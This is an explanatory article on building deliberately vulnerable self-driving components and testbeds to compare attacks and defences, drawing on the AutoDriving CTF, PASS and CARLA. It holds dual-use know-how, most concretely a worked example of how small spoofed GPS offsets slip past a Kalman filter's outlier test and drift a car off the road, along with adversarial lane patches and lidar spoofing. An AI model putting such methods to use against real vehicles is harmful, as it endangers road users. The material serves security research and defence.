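# Building deliberately vulnerable self-driving components to test attacks and defences

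## What a deliberately vulnerable driving component is, and why researchers build one

A deliberately vulnerable driving component is self-driving software with a known weakness that researchers have added or knowingly left in place, so that they and others can attack it safely. It may be an image-recognition model that a printed pattern can fool, or a small program that reads satellite positions and contains a planted bug. Researchers put the component in a simulated car, a model car or, less often, a full-size one, then run an attack and record what the vehicle does. They can then add a defence and repeat the attack. The idea comes from computer security, where teachers and researchers have long written flawed software on purpose.

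### From the camera to the brake

The driving stack is the software that turns sensor data into steering, throttle and braking. Suppose a car approaches a junction with a stop sign and its camera takes one picture.

The picture goes first to the perception software. An object detector, usually a neural network, marks the region that contains the sign and attaches a label and a confidence score. A tracker then matches this detection with those from earlier pictures. Detectors sometimes miss objects, so designers have the tracker keep an object on its list for a while after the detector loses it. Other perception models find lane lines, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. Many cars also carry radar and a lidar sensor, which measures distances with laser pulses.

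Alongside perception, localisation software works out where the car is from satellite positioning, motion sensors, lidar or a mixture of these. Prediction software estimates where the surrounding vehicles and pedestrians will go next. Planning software uses all of this to compute a path and a speed, which here means a smooth stop before the line. Control software converts the plan into commands, and the car's hardware applies the brake. *PASS* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes this division as typical of industrial systems. Apollo, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, and Autoware are open-source stacks that follow it. A third open-source program, openpilot, has the narrower job of steering and braking while a human driver supervises.

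Some developers replace most of the chain with a single neural network that turns sensor data into driving commands. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on the AI in driving systems, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) regarded such end-to-end designs as demonstrations. That judgement is now dated, because Tesla has put largely end-to-end software into customers' cars. The modular stack is still easier to experiment on, because a researcher can swap one part for another.

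Once the car brakes, it is slower and further along the road, so the next picture differs from the one it would have taken otherwise. A test that includes this feedback is a closed-loop test. Playing recorded video to an object detector is an open-loop test, because the recording stays the same whatever the detector reports. The difference matters in security work. Hiding the stop sign in a handful of frames may not change the car's behaviour, because the tracker still holds the sign and the plan is still to stop. But an attack that pushes the car slightly off course may grow worse with every frame, because each error changes the view from which the software computes the next command.

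For this reason, researchers distinguish two kinds of measurement. A component-level result describes one part alone, such as the share of frames in which the detector misses the sign. A system-level result describes what the whole vehicle does, such as whether it crosses the stop line, leaves its lane or hits something. Shen and colleagues reviewed 54 attacks and 9 defences published between roughly 2017 and 2021 and found that only 16 of the 63 had been tested at the system level. The distinction has since become common, and *Safety2Drive* (2025), a benchmark of dangerous traffic scenarios, sorts earlier evaluations into the same two categories.

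### Component, testbed, benchmark

Researchers sometimes make a driving component vulnerable by adding a flaw. For example, they can write a memory error into the code that parses satellite data in a real driving stack, then hand it out as a target. With neural networks, there is usually no need to add one. Shen and colleagues start from the observation that today's deep-learning models are generally open to adversarial attack, meaning inputs designed to make the model err. A standard, unmodified object detector already has this weakness. It becomes a deliberately vulnerable component when researchers decide to use it as a target and document what is wrong with it. Researchers can also create a vulnerability by leaving out a safeguard, such as a second sensor to check the position a car gets from satellite signals.

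Testing a component on its own cannot show what a car will do, so researchers use a testbed that combines the component with the vehicle, its surroundings, a way to feed in the attack and a way to measure the outcome. For a weak stop-sign detector, the testbed might include a simulated street, a simulated car with the rest of its driving stack, an interface that accepts altered images of the sign, and a program that records where the car stops.

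A testbed becomes a benchmark when its makers fix the scenarios, rules and scores so that results from different groups can be compared. If one group tests its altered sign at 10 miles an hour in sunshine and another at 30 in rain, both can report a success rate, but nobody can tell which attack is stronger. Even if both testbeds are excellent, the groups have no benchmark until they agree on the speed, the weather, the starting distance and what counts as a failure to stop.

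### Where the practice comes from

Web developers have had targets of this kind for many years. WebGoat, a training application from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), is a website with intentional security holes. Learners install it on their own machines and break into it, which is legal and harmless because it holds nobody's data. They also know that each hole exists, so they learn something about their own technique when they fail to exploit one. On an unknown website, an attack might fail only because the site is secure.

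Capture-the-flag contests (CTFs) turned the exercise into a competition. The organisers prepare flawed programs and hide a "flag", normally a secret string of text, where only a successful attacker can reach it. DEF CON, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas, has held one every year since 1996, according to SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025). CTFs come in two main formats. In an attack-and-defence contest, each team runs its own copy of the vulnerable services and must protect it while breaking into the other teams' copies. In a "jeopardy" contest, named after the American quiz show, teams earn points by solving separate puzzles chosen from a board.

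Organisers can adapt the jeopardy format to driving software by scoring teams on the car's behaviour instead of on whether they find a secret string. Finding a string is a poor test of whether a team can make a car leave its lane. The team submits an image or a series of false sensor readings, the organisers run the simulation, and the team scores if the car crashes or breaks a traffic rule.

### Why researchers do not simply use an ordinary car

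*Security Test Platform for Autonomous Driving* (Zelle, Rieke and Krauß, 2019), by security engineers at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany, lists the obstacles to buying a car with automated driving features and attacking that instead. Vehicles are expensive and closed source, they need special test equipment, and an experiment can damage them. They also contain high-voltage systems and airbag explosives. According to the paper, security researchers therefore mostly fell back on theoretical models and estimates.

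Closed software is perhaps the most serious of these problems. When an attack on a commercial car fails, an outsider often cannot tell whether the detector withstood it, the tracker corrected the detector's error, or an unrelated safety function prevented the failure. Defences are even harder to test, because doing so generally means changing the software, and the manufacturer does not release the source code. In an open stack, the researcher can log the output of every part and insert the defence where it belongs.

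Most attacks in this literature aim to cause a collision or a traffic violation, so a successful experiment on a moving car is by design an accident or close to one. Tsuruoka and colleagues, who build a full-size test vehicle, noted in a demonstration described in USENIX's *VehicleSec '25 Demo and Poster Session* (2025) that researchers still do most end-to-end security tests in simulation because of cost and safety.

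Shen and colleagues put the cost of one fully equipped research car at about $250,000, as do Hu and colleagues. The two papers share several authors and take the number from earlier work, so it is better to count it as one estimate, and it is now at least four years old. The equipment on the Lincoln MKZ shown on the project page of *SoK* makes the figure believable. The car has a lidar, five cameras, two long-range radars and high-grade satellite and inertial positioning. It also needs an industrial computer with a graphics processor, an emergency stop switch and electronic control of its steering and pedals. The price of the car does not cover a test track or the engineers' time, and few university groups can pay for all three.

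Even when a group can afford the car, readers of its paper cannot repeat the experiment. Shen and colleagues found source code for 7 of the 34 security-conference papers in their survey. Of 12 studies of attacks on sensors, one had released its attack code. More than half of the comparable papers from computer-vision and machine-learning conferences came with code. Shen and colleagues think the difference arises because many of these attacks depend on custom hardware, which is much harder to share than a program. They doubt that security researchers are less willing to share.

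A private target also makes it impossible to rank results. If one team reports a 90 per cent success rate against its own car and another reports 60 per cent against a different car, the second attack may still be better, because its target may have been harder to attack. Shen and colleagues add that the setting alone can decide the outcome, since braking distances differ widely between highways and local roads. They conclude that system-level results are comparable only when they use the same scenario and calculate the score in the same way. A shared vulnerable component removes one large source of confusion, because every team attacks the same target.

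Researchers give up realism when they build such a component. An open-source stack with a standard detector differs from the software in a commercial robotaxi, so a defence that works on one may fail on the other. This limitation is often acceptable for comparing two attacks, or the same attack with and without a defence. Finding out whether a particular commercial car is safe still requires testing that car.

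### The AutoDriving CTF

The most sustained public effort to build such targets for automated driving began as a contest, the AutoDriving CTF, which Baidu's security division first held on 26 September 2020. Murray (2020), writing for the University of California, Irvine, called it the world's first capture-the-flag competition focused on autonomous driving security. Twenty-four teams played for 24 hours, and Irvine's team, ASGuard, won. Its leader, Qi Alfred Chen, and its captain, Junjie Shen, later wrote the *SoK* and *PASS* papers with researchers from Baidu. The first two editions of the contest used a prototype of PASS, their evaluation platform.

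In 2021 the contest moved to DEF CON. The conference's founder, who goes by the name Dark Tangent, posted *AutoDriving CTF at DEF CON 29*, an announcement in which the organisers gave three goals:

1. To demonstrate the security risks of poorly designed driving systems, make security professionals more aware of them, and encourage those professionals to propose defences and detection tools.
2. To let players learn attack and defence in an environment that is controlled, repeatable and visible.
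3. To build a set of vulnerable driving components for security research and for evaluating defences.

The first two goals would suit almost any hacking contest. The third is more ambitious because a component for defence research has to remain usable long after the contest, when an ordinary puzzle would no longer be needed. It has to run on other people's machines, and its weakness has to be documented.

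That year's contest ran from 6 p.m. on 5 August to 6 p.m. the next day, according to the schedule in DEF CON's *AutoDriving CTF Contest*. Because of the pandemic, teams competed online and every challenge ran in a simulator.

Sources disagree on how many teams took part. Shen and colleagues give "over 100 teams" for the 2021 contest alone, while Hu and colleagues use nearly the same words for 2020 and 2021 together. Capozziello (2021), in *Team Cacti places fifth at Baidu Autodriving Capture the Flag competition*, reports over 90. The organisers' 2022 announcement, which number6 posted as *Auto Driving CTF*, says that more than 100 teams entered in 2021 and 93 of them had valid scores, which explains most of the disagreement. "Over 100" is therefore correct for 2021 alone and for the two years combined, though it understates the combined total unless most of the 24 teams from 2020 came back.

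For DEF CON 30, in 2022, the organisers planned a hybrid event, with some challenges on site and some that involved real vehicles. DEF CON's *AutoDriving CTF contest* records that the 2023 contest was also held both online and in person. By then the organisers had changed the first goal's wording from the risks of "poorly designed" systems to the security implications of design decisions. The new wording is fairer, since even a competent engineer who picks a standard neural network inherits its weaknesses. In the 2024 announcement, DEF CON's *AutoDriving CTF*, the organisers kept the revised first goal and the exact wording of the third, and promised traffic conflicts taken from real driving logs, such as jaywalking pedestrians and double-parked vehicles.

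It is unclear whether the contest has run since. DEF CON listed it on its forum as a 2024 contest. No announcement of a 2025 or 2026 edition was found, but this is weak evidence that none took place, because DEF CON's 2025 forum index shows only the number of contest topics (13), not their titles.

There is some evidence that the targets were useful beyond the contest they were made for. Capozziello's article describes a University at Buffalo team that came fifth in 2021 after practising on the 2020 challenges. A student in the same laboratory took up a research question that arose from the contest. Shen and colleagues asked the five winning teams of 2021 about the platform, and all five said that it had helped them solve the challenges. This evidence comes from only a few teams and concerns training more than the evaluation of defences, which was the harder half of the third goal. The 2022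 and 2024 announcements offer newcomers videos and summaries of earlier contests, but neither describes a finished collection of components to download.

### Contests on production hardware

Pwn2Own Automotive also invites hackers to attack vehicle technology, but its targets are products already on sale rather than components built to be vulnerable. The organiser, the Zero Day Initiative, pays researchers for flaws that nobody has reported before, known as zero-days. *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports 76 unique zero-days over three days in January 2026, for which the contest paid $1,047,000. The targets on the last day were electric car chargers and infotainment units from Alpine, Kenwood and Sony, none of which was part of a driving stack.

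On that last day, a team that broke into an Alpine unit through a new flaw earned $5,000, while another that attacked the same model through a flaw an earlier contestant had already used received $2,500. Pwn2Own has good reason to pay less for a repeated flaw, since a vendor needs to hear about a bug only once. A benchmark has a different aim and needs many teams to attack the same detector so that their results can be compared.

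After Pwn2Own, the vendors learn of the flaws and can repair them. Each update makes the products safer but also removes the flaws that researchers could use as test targets. A researcher who wants to try a new defence a year later would have to find an unpatched unit or rebuild the flaw from a published description, which means making a deliberately vulnerable component.

Some contests use a manufacturer's own hardware but plant the goals, as in any CTF. At the Car Hacking Village in 2025, teams of up to 20 people worked on two supplied vehicles, a Rivian R1T pickup and a Rivian electric delivery van, and the organisers had hidden flags in the software of both, according to PASMAG's *Car Hacking Village 2025* (2025). Another laboratory would need the same two vehicles and the same prepared software to repeat the exercise.

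## Choosing the weakness and setting the attacker's limits

The builder of a vulnerable component has to decide what is wrong with it and what an attacker may do to it. The weakness can come from a learned model's errors, a fault planted in ordinary code, an input that the component accepts without checking, or bad logic in the planner. The source determines how the builder can prove that the weakness exists, how to remove it for a comparison run, and how far a result applies to real cars. The AutoDriving CTF challenges that Dark Tangent posted for DEF CON 29 cover all four sources.

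### Errors of a learned model

In the lane-detection challenge, a simulated car drives along a straight road and steers by the lane lines that a neural network finds in the camera picture. Players submit an image, which the organisers place on a fixed area of the road surface. To succeed, the image must distort the detected lines in a certain number of frames and make the car leave its lane. It must also shift the lines in the same direction each time, because otherwise the car only zigzags.

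Nobody plants this weakness, so the builder has to show that it exists, for example by producing at least one image that exploits it and reporting how often the attack succeeds. Removing it is harder because it cannot be deleted like a faulty line of code, but the builder can change the network's surroundings instead. A run on the bare road shows whether the car keeps its lane without an attack, and a run with random blotches of the same size shows whether any odd marking would have the same effect. The simulator can also pass the true lane lines to the steering software in place of the network's output, and if the car still leaves its lane, the network is not the cause.

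A successful attack exposes a weakness in the network under test and perhaps in similar ones. If the target is the model that openpilot ships, that weakness is in software people use on the road, whereas an attack on a small network trained for the contest shows little more than that such networks can fail, which researchers already knew.

### A planted software fault

The organisers also planned a few conventional hacking puzzles. They would take program logic from a driving stack, such as the parser that splits incoming GPS messages into fields, and add a flaw that lets players read a secret file. The builder knows the weakness is present because they wrote it, and they can compile a second copy without it. The comparison is clean because the two programs differ by only a few lines.

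Both copies still need testing. *VAST* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI hacking agents, warns that a working reference exploit does not prove that a scenario runs the flaw it is meant to contain. An audit of the framework's scenarios led its developers to withdraw seven topics and narrow the claims made for five others. A simple precaution is to run the exploit against the repaired copy. If it still succeeds, it depends on something other than the planted flaw.

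To get a system-level result, the builder also has to connect the parser to the localisation software and record how the car drives once the attacker controls the parser's output.

### An input that the component accepts without checking

*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) explains that civilian GPS signals carry no authentication, so a receiver may lock onto a stronger forged signal. In the GPS challenge, players send a series of false positions through the simulator, and they win if the car leaves its lane. If a false position makes the localisation software place the car half a metre too far to the right, the control software steers it half a metre to the left.

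The builder knows this weakness exists because they chose which checks to leave out. They can switch it off by restoring a check or feeding in the true positions. But an attack's success against a car that relies on GPS alone is little evidence that it would work on a robotaxi, because highly automated cars mostly combine GPS with lidar and motion sensors.

In the lidar challenge, players defend. They receive a recording of lidar frames from before an incident and must identify the ones an attacker altered. Three puzzles that Allenpandas published as *LiDAR Spoofing Forensics Datasets* closely match this design, although the page does not name the contest. In the "blackout" puzzle, a blinding effect leaves noise close to the sensor. In "shift", the altered frames are off by one metre along one axis. In "noise", the changes are no larger than ordinary sensor noise, and players also receive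 the positions the car computed.

Each recording contains three altered files. The builder knows exactly which files were altered and can compare them with the original recording. But the instructions tell players how many there are, which makes the task easier than a real investigation, where nobody knows whether any frame is false.

### Faulty planning logic

In "CrashMe, On Road!", players control the vehicles around the self-driving car. They try to make it mispredict the traffic and swerve into another vehicle or the kerb. The organisers bar players' vehicles from following a path that would itself hit the car. Otherwise, players could score by ramming it, which would not test the planner.

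It is often hard to say whether a planner has made a mistake, because a planner that brakes may just be careful, whereas a parser that crashes is clearly faulty. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), a study of planners that an attacker can make needlessly cautious, lists among its main difficulties the lack of a test oracle, which is a rule that separates correct from incorrect behaviour. The study's method measures how close each planning decision comes to breaking a stated rule. A contest builder can likewise write the rule before the test, for example that the car must not stop for an object entirely outside its lane. The study also cites reports of excessive caution in real cars from Waymo, Uber and Volvo.

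In a comparison run, the builder can give the planner the true positions of all vehicles, so that a perception error cannot explain the crash. They can then replay the same traffic with a corrected planner. If the crash no longer happens, that is good evidence of a logic error in the original planner, though another company's planner may not have the same error.

The attacking vehicles also need physical limits. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), the attack program chooses steering and acceleration instead of positions, so a model of the vehicle always produces a path a car could drive. The program also keeps the attacker on the drivable area, clear of other road users and within realistic acceleration and jerk. Its main objective draws the attacker towards the path the tested car is about to take. This works well for generating dangerous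 scenes, but some of the resulting collisions may be the attacker's fault, so the contest's rule is better suited to finding planning errors.

Some driving systems have no separate planner to test. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacks networks that turn camera images directly into a planned path. Here the builder has no list of detected objects to correct, so the builder cannot tell a perception error from a planning error. It makes more sense to treat the whole network as a learned model with errors of its own.

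### Raising the difficulty

A challenge is no use for ranking attacks if everyone solves it or nobody does, so the organisers planned several levels for most of their challenges.

One way to make a level harder is to tell the attacker less. A white-box attacker has the network's structure and weights and can calculate which changes to an image will mislead it, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the results. The organisers proposed a black-box version of the lane challenge as a harder level. *Off the Rails* assumes a white-box attacker for its main experiments and reports black-box results separately, so readers can see how much the attack depends on knowing the network's structure and weights.

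Tighter limits on the input also make the challenges harder. In the lane challenge, the organisers can require the image to work in more frames. In the GPS challenge, they require every false position to stay within a certain radius of the car's real one, and in the lidar challenge they require subtler alterations.

The organisers can also add a defence. In the hardest GPS level, the car combines GPS with other sensors. For the 2022 contest, number6 announced a stop-sign challenge in which the car had an object tracker. Players should know about such a defence, because a real attacker may study it and redesign the attack.

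Organisers should change one of these settings at a time. If they shrink the GPS radius and add lidar together, and an attack then fails, they can't tell which change stopped it. They also need their own working solution for each level. Without one, they won't know whether a level that defeats every team has a strong defence or is impossible.

### Why a second sensor weakens a false position

Most localisation software that combines sensors uses a Kalman filter, a method for merging a predicted position with a new measurement. The filter gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. A version that tracks only the car's sideways position is enough to show the effect. It needs two quantities: P, the variance (squared uncertainty) of the prediction, and R, the variance of the measurement. At each measurement the filter does the following:

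- It computes a weight, called the gain: K = P / (P + R).
- It moves the estimate towards the measurement: new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction).
- It reduces the uncertainty: new P = (1 − K) × P.

Suppose the prediction and the GPS reading each have a typical error of half a metre, so P and R are both 0.25. The gain is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. An attacker now reports a position one metre to the right of the car. The estimate moves half a metre to the right, so the car steers half a metre to the left.

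Filters usually also include an outlier test. In one dimension, the test divides the squared difference between measurement and prediction by P + R and rejects the measurement if the result exceeds a threshold, usually 3.841. The false reading scores 1 / 0.5 = 2 and passes, whereas a jump of two metres would score 4 / 0.5 = 8 and fail. The test therefore limits how large a sudden false jump can be, but it still accepts smaller ones.

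After the update, P is 0.125. If the car's movement adds another 0.125 before the next reading, P returns to 0.25 and the gain stays at 0.5. Each reading then halves the remaining gap, as long as the attacker keeps reporting a position one metre to the right of the real one. The error grows to 0.75 metres, then 0.88, then 0.94. According to *Drift with Devil*, a car on a local road leaves the pavement after a sideways deviation of 0.895 metres, so four readings are enough.

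We now add a lidar system that finds the car's position by matching laser scans to a map, with a typical error of 10 centimetres (R = 0.01). It reports the true position just after each false GPS reading. After the first GPS update, P is 0.125, so the gain for the lidar is 0.125 / 0.135, or about 0.93. The filter removes 93 per cent of the error, which falls from 50 centimetres to 4. The table gives the error in metres after each round of readings. In its last row, the lidar's typical error is one metre, as might happen in heavy rain or with an outdated map.

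| Sensors | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False GPS only | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| False GPS and precise lidar | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| False GPS and uncertain lidar | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

A second sensor helps only to the extent that the filter gives it weight. The error never builds up with precise lidar, but with uncertain lidar it eventually settles at about 0.80 metres, roughly twenty times as much.

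The choice of radius also matters in this example, because the simple filter's error cannot grow larger than the false offset. If the organisers set the radius at 0.8 metres, no player could push the car off the road, even with the lidar switched off.

In *Drift with Devil*, Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in the fusion software of Baidu's Apollo, which receives five lidar positions for every GPS position. They searched exhaustively for the false positions that would cause the largest error within ten seconds. On artificial sensor data without noise, the largest error was 7.6 centimetres. On a recorded four-minute drive, the largest error stayed below 0.895 metres in 76 per cent of the ten-second windows but exceeded two metres in 14 per cent.

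The large errors mostly arose when the filter's position estimate was uncertain or the lidar reported high uncertainty. The filter then gave GPS more weight, and its estimate drifted so far that the outlier test began to reject the correct lidar readings. An attack that waited for such moments pushed the estimate off the road in at least 97 per cent of attempts, provided it could last two minutes. A benchmark that uses only clean, simulated sensor data would therefore make fusion look safer than it is. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) proposes lane detection as a further defence, which a builder could offer as another level.

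### Faults in real driving software

A builder will want a planted fault to resemble those that programmers make by accident. In *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such faults in several versions of Apollo, Autoware and AirSim, a simulator that they count as a driving system. They used CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for risky patterns without running it. Integer overflow made up 59.6 per cent of the findings and improper input validation 16.1 per cent.

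An integer overflow occurs when a calculation produces a number too large for the memory set aside for it, so the stored value is wrong. In one case from Autoware, the program adds the position and width of an image region to check that the region fits inside the picture. If the sum overflows, a region that is too large can pass the check. Improper input validation means a program uses outside data without checking it properly.

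The headline percentages need some care because Cheng and colleagues added up the findings from every version they tested, so a flaw that survived five versions could count five times. Most of the overflow findings were also only warnings, the less serious grade. In Apollo's C++ code, overflow accounted for 77 per cent of the warnings but 2.3 per cent of the errors, while input validation accounted for 65.3 per cent of the errors. The researchers reported four frequent problems to Apollo's developers and two to Autoware's developers, who fixed both within a month. They describe this response as evidence of a tangible effect on driving systems, but they report no test of how any flaw changes a car's driving.

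The ranking also depends on the scanner. In *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles*, Haque, Erfan and colleagues (2025) ran other scanners on Apollo, Autoware's core code and openpilot. Flawfinder and Bandit most often reported poor handling of exceptional conditions, followed by copying data without checking its size. More than half of the 2,249 findings from those two scanners came from openpilot's Python files. A third scanner, Semgrep, most often reported code that might let an attacker run system commands. Integer overflow was not among Semgrep's ten most common findings.

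The location of the warnings may be a better guide to choosing a weakness than their type. Cheng and colleagues found them concentrated in code that handles sensor data, especially lidar and satellite positioning. Apollo's copy of RTKLIB, an open-source positioning library, averaged 14.9 errors and 54.3 warnings per version. A GPS parser is therefore a believable place to plant a fault such as a missing size check or an overflow.

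### Are planted faults representative?

A believable fault can still be too easy to find. *Evaluating Manual Intervention to Address the Challenges of Bug Finding with KLEE* (2018) argues that injected flaws are not guaranteed to resemble those in real code. It raises similar doubts about other artificial collections, including 1,276 small programs modelled on automotive software.

Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) tested the objection on ordinary software in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*. They ran eight fuzzers, programs that feed a target huge numbers of altered inputs to try to make it crash, on 20 targets for more than 80 years of processor time in total. The fuzzers found most of the planted bugs in many of the targets, including all 137 in one version of a data-processing program, but none of the 50 publicly reported real bugs in the same collection. The planted bugs tended to lie close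 to the code a program runs most often, where fuzzers reach them easily. Newer injection methods made planted bugs harder to find, but still much easier than real ones.

These results are a strong reason not to treat a tool's score on planted faults as an estimate of its performance on real software. Planted faults are still useful because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in real software. A builder who plants ten faults knows that a tool that finds eight has missed two, but a tool that finds eight bugs in an ordinary driving stack may have missed none or hundreds. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) notes that even collections of known real bugs vary in how well their makers have established the facts about them, and some bugs come without proof that they exist.

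*ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a function in a real program that contains two separate errors of the same type, only one of which the official repair fixes. A scoring system that checks only the type and location of a reported error would give credit to a tool that found the unrepaired one instead. In nearly 60 per cent of the 1,000 real vulnerabilities in the paper's benchmark, the lines changed by the repair did not include everything needed to understand the flaw.

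Sun and colleagues also report that current AI systems often score near the maximum on artificial vulnerabilities, so those tests no longer distinguish good systems from better ones. The scores may be high partly because the models have seen the tests before, since *OpenAnt* (2026) points out that well-known public test suites may appear in their training data.

A sensible compromise is to compare tools or defences on planted faults, then repeat the test on a few real faults that developers have already repaired. With the overflow in Autoware, for example, a builder could restore the faulty code, check whether an attacker's input can reach it, and use the repaired version for comparison.

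The objection is weaker for learned models, because nobody plants their errors. With these models, the builder has to ask whether the chosen network resembles the ones in real cars.

### A threat-model template

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) is a good example. Its attacker may fix a static pattern to a vehicle they control, but has no knowledge of the victim's tracking, prediction or planning software, and does not spoof sensors or break into the car's software. *Drift with Devil* assumes that the attacker follows the victim's car and tracks its position accurately in real time. This is a demanding assumption, but the paper states it openly, so readers can judge whether it is realistic.

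The template below has room for the same information, plus the comparison runs. The example is a hypothetical GPS challenge that uses the simple filter described above.

| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Software, version and vulnerable part | One-dimensional Kalman filter in a simulated car |
| Weakness | Its source, and how the builder confirmed it | Unchecked GPS input; the builder's own solution works |
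| Goal | The event that counts as success | The car moves 0.895 m sideways and leaves the road |
| Knowledge | Code, model weights, defences and number of trial runs | Full filter design, including defences; 20 trial runs |
| Permitted changes | Every input that the attacker controls | The GPS position, once a second |
| Limits | Size, timing and duration of the changes | Within 1 m of the car's real position, for up to 60 seconds |
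| Forbidden changes | Everything that the attacker must leave alone | Lidar, map, software and other vehicles |
| Setting | Road, speed, weather and starting point | Straight local road, 40 km/h, dry, centre of the lane |
| Defences | What is active at each level | Level 1: outlier test. Level 2: outlier test and precise lidar |
| Comparison runs | Runs without the attack or without the weakness | True GPS positions; the same false positions with lidar added |
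| Measurements | Component-level and system-level results | Error in the estimated position; the car's largest sideways movement |
| Scope | Real systems to which the result may apply | Level 1: cars that rely on GPS alone. Level 2: similar filters with reliable lidar |

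## Building the testbed around the component

The builder now has to supply the car, road and driving stack specified in a threat model like the one above. Most of this work is the same for every attack, so Hu and colleagues designed PASS as a shared platform. Researchers would add only their own attack or defence and reuse everything else.

### The parts of PASS

The driving stack, one of the five parts of PASS, contains the component under test. Researchers can load a complete open-source stack or a simpler modular pipeline, whose parts they select in a readable configuration file.

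A simulator provides the car and its surroundings. Hu and colleagues used SVL, which its developers have since discontinued. A scenario file sets the car's starting position and sensors, the drivable area, and the vehicles, pedestrians and signals nearby. The prototype covered 45 stop-sign scenarios and almost 1,000 traffic-light scenarios. Shen and colleagues can also run the stack on real vehicles, but they use the vehicles mainly to improve the simulation.

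The bridge carries sensor data from the simulator to the driving stack and brings driving commands back. Researchers can attach their own functions to it to read or change the data as it passes through.

Attacks and defences are plug-ins of three types. A physical-world plug-in places objects in the scene, a sensor plug-in changes or checks the data on the bridge, and a software plug-in adds or replaces a part inside the stack.

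The last part calculates the scores. It collects measurements from all the others, so a single run can give both component-level and system-level results.

Later platforms have a similar layout. *MetAdv* (2025) offers 23 digital and 10 physical attacks through modular interfaces to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that is now the usual choice for this work.

### One simulation step

For their stop-sign tests, Shen and colleagues ran everything from detection to planning 20 times a second. Suppose the car approaches the sign at 20 miles an hour, or 8.9 metres per second. It moves about 45 centimetres in each step, which goes as follows:

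1. The simulator draws the scene as the camera would see it. A physical-world plug-in has already acted by this point, for example by putting a printed pattern on the sign.
2. The picture crosses the bridge. A sensor plug-in acts here, for example by blurring the picture.
3. The detector looks for the sign, and the tracker updates its list of objects. A software plug-in acts inside the stack. It can swap the detector for one with a hidden backdoor, or add a defence that checks whether two sensors agree.
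4. The planner compares the distance to the sign with the braking distance. At the planner's deceleration of 3.4 metres per second squared, the car needs 11.8 metres to stop.
5. The control software runs 100 times a second, so it updates the steering, throttle and brake commands five times for each new plan.
6. The commands cross the bridge, the simulator moves the car, and the next picture shows the scene from the new position.

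The scoring part records what happened at each stage, so the builder can see whether an attack that fooled the detector then failed at the tracker. In this pipeline, the tracker adds a sign after four frames with a detection and removes it only after 40 consecutive misses. Those 40 misses take two seconds, during which the car travels almost 18 metres.

The type of plug-in also determines which difficulties the attack has to overcome. The simulator draws a pattern on a sign from the correct angle and distance and in the current light, any of which can spoil the pattern. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* that CARLA's daytime lighting bleached the colours of their patches, so they had to design the patches to allow for the bleaching.

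A sensor plug-in avoids these difficulties because it can write any values into the data. The researcher therefore needs separate evidence that a real attacker could produce the same values. Shen and colleagues describe several models of how attacks affect sensor data, including the blur that sound waves cause in a stabilised camera and the number of false points that a laser can add to a lidar scan. They note that physical experiments or earlier studies support these models.

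A software plug-in requires the strongest assumption, namely that the attacker has already broken into the car's computer or tampered with the model before its release.

### Choosing a driving stack

A modular pipeline is the easiest stack to experiment on. Shen and colleagues built three versions that differ in how they handle the stop sign's position. One estimates the distance from the sign's apparent size, another looks up the distance to the junction on a map, and the third combines the camera's detections with a sign stored in the map. If an attack works on the first two versions and fails on the third, the stored sign is the likely reason.

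However, the builder's settings can decide the result. Shen and colleagues took the 40-frame limit from earlier research on tracking. With a limit of ten frames, the tracker would drop the sign after half a second, and the same attack would look much stronger.

A full open-source stack leaves fewer of these decisions to the builder, but it is harder to connect. In *CARLA-Autoware-Bridge*, Kaljavesi, Kerbl and colleagues (2024) connected Autoware to CARLA. They had to supply a 3D model of the car, a description of its sensors and a map, which they converted from CARLA's format to Autoware's and corrected by hand. They also had to convert coordinates, because the two programs' axes point in different directions.

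The driving commands did not match either. Autoware sends a target speed, an acceleration and a tyre angle, while CARLA takes pedal positions and a steering-wheel angle. Before Kaljavesi and colleagues added a steering conversion, the car left its lane at the first sharp turn and Autoware switched itself off, even though no attack was involved. With the conversion, the car stayed in its lane through all three turns of the test.

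Their test computer had an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card and 192 gigabytes of memory, but adding a second full-HD camera still pushed the simulation below 30 frames per second. They chose Autoware over Apollo partly because Autoware uses ROS 2, a message system common in robotics research, and partly because they considered Apollo poorly documented. Apollo is still a practical option, since *Text2Scenario* (2025) connects it, Autoware and two other driving systems to CARLA. PASS also supports openpilot, whose narrower job makes it a natural target for attacks on lane keeping.

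Stacks also differ in how well they drive when nobody attacks them. In the *Text2Scenario* tests of four systems, violations of one type ranged from 0 for Autoware to 24 for Dora-RS. A builder who compares attacks across stacks therefore also needs each stack's results without an attack.

### Using agents written by others

The third option is to attack driving programs, called agents, that other researchers have written and trained. The CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition, is a good source of agents because every entry has to use the same interface.

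CARLA's *Get started with Leaderboard 2.1* describes an agent as Python code with a few standard functions. One prepares the agent for a route. Another lists the sensors it needs and where they sit on the car, with a limit of eight cameras, two lidars and four radars. A third receives the sensor data at every time step and must return a steering, throttle and brake command. The last cleans up at the end. A separate file defines each route's start, end, weather and traffic situations.

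A tester can change the scene or the sensor data without opening the agent's code. Wong and colleagues ran three agents, NEAT, TCP and Rails, with the code, settings and model weights their developers had submitted, and attacked them by loading patches into the scene during the simulation. They also extended the Leaderboard's logging to record each model's inputs and outputs.

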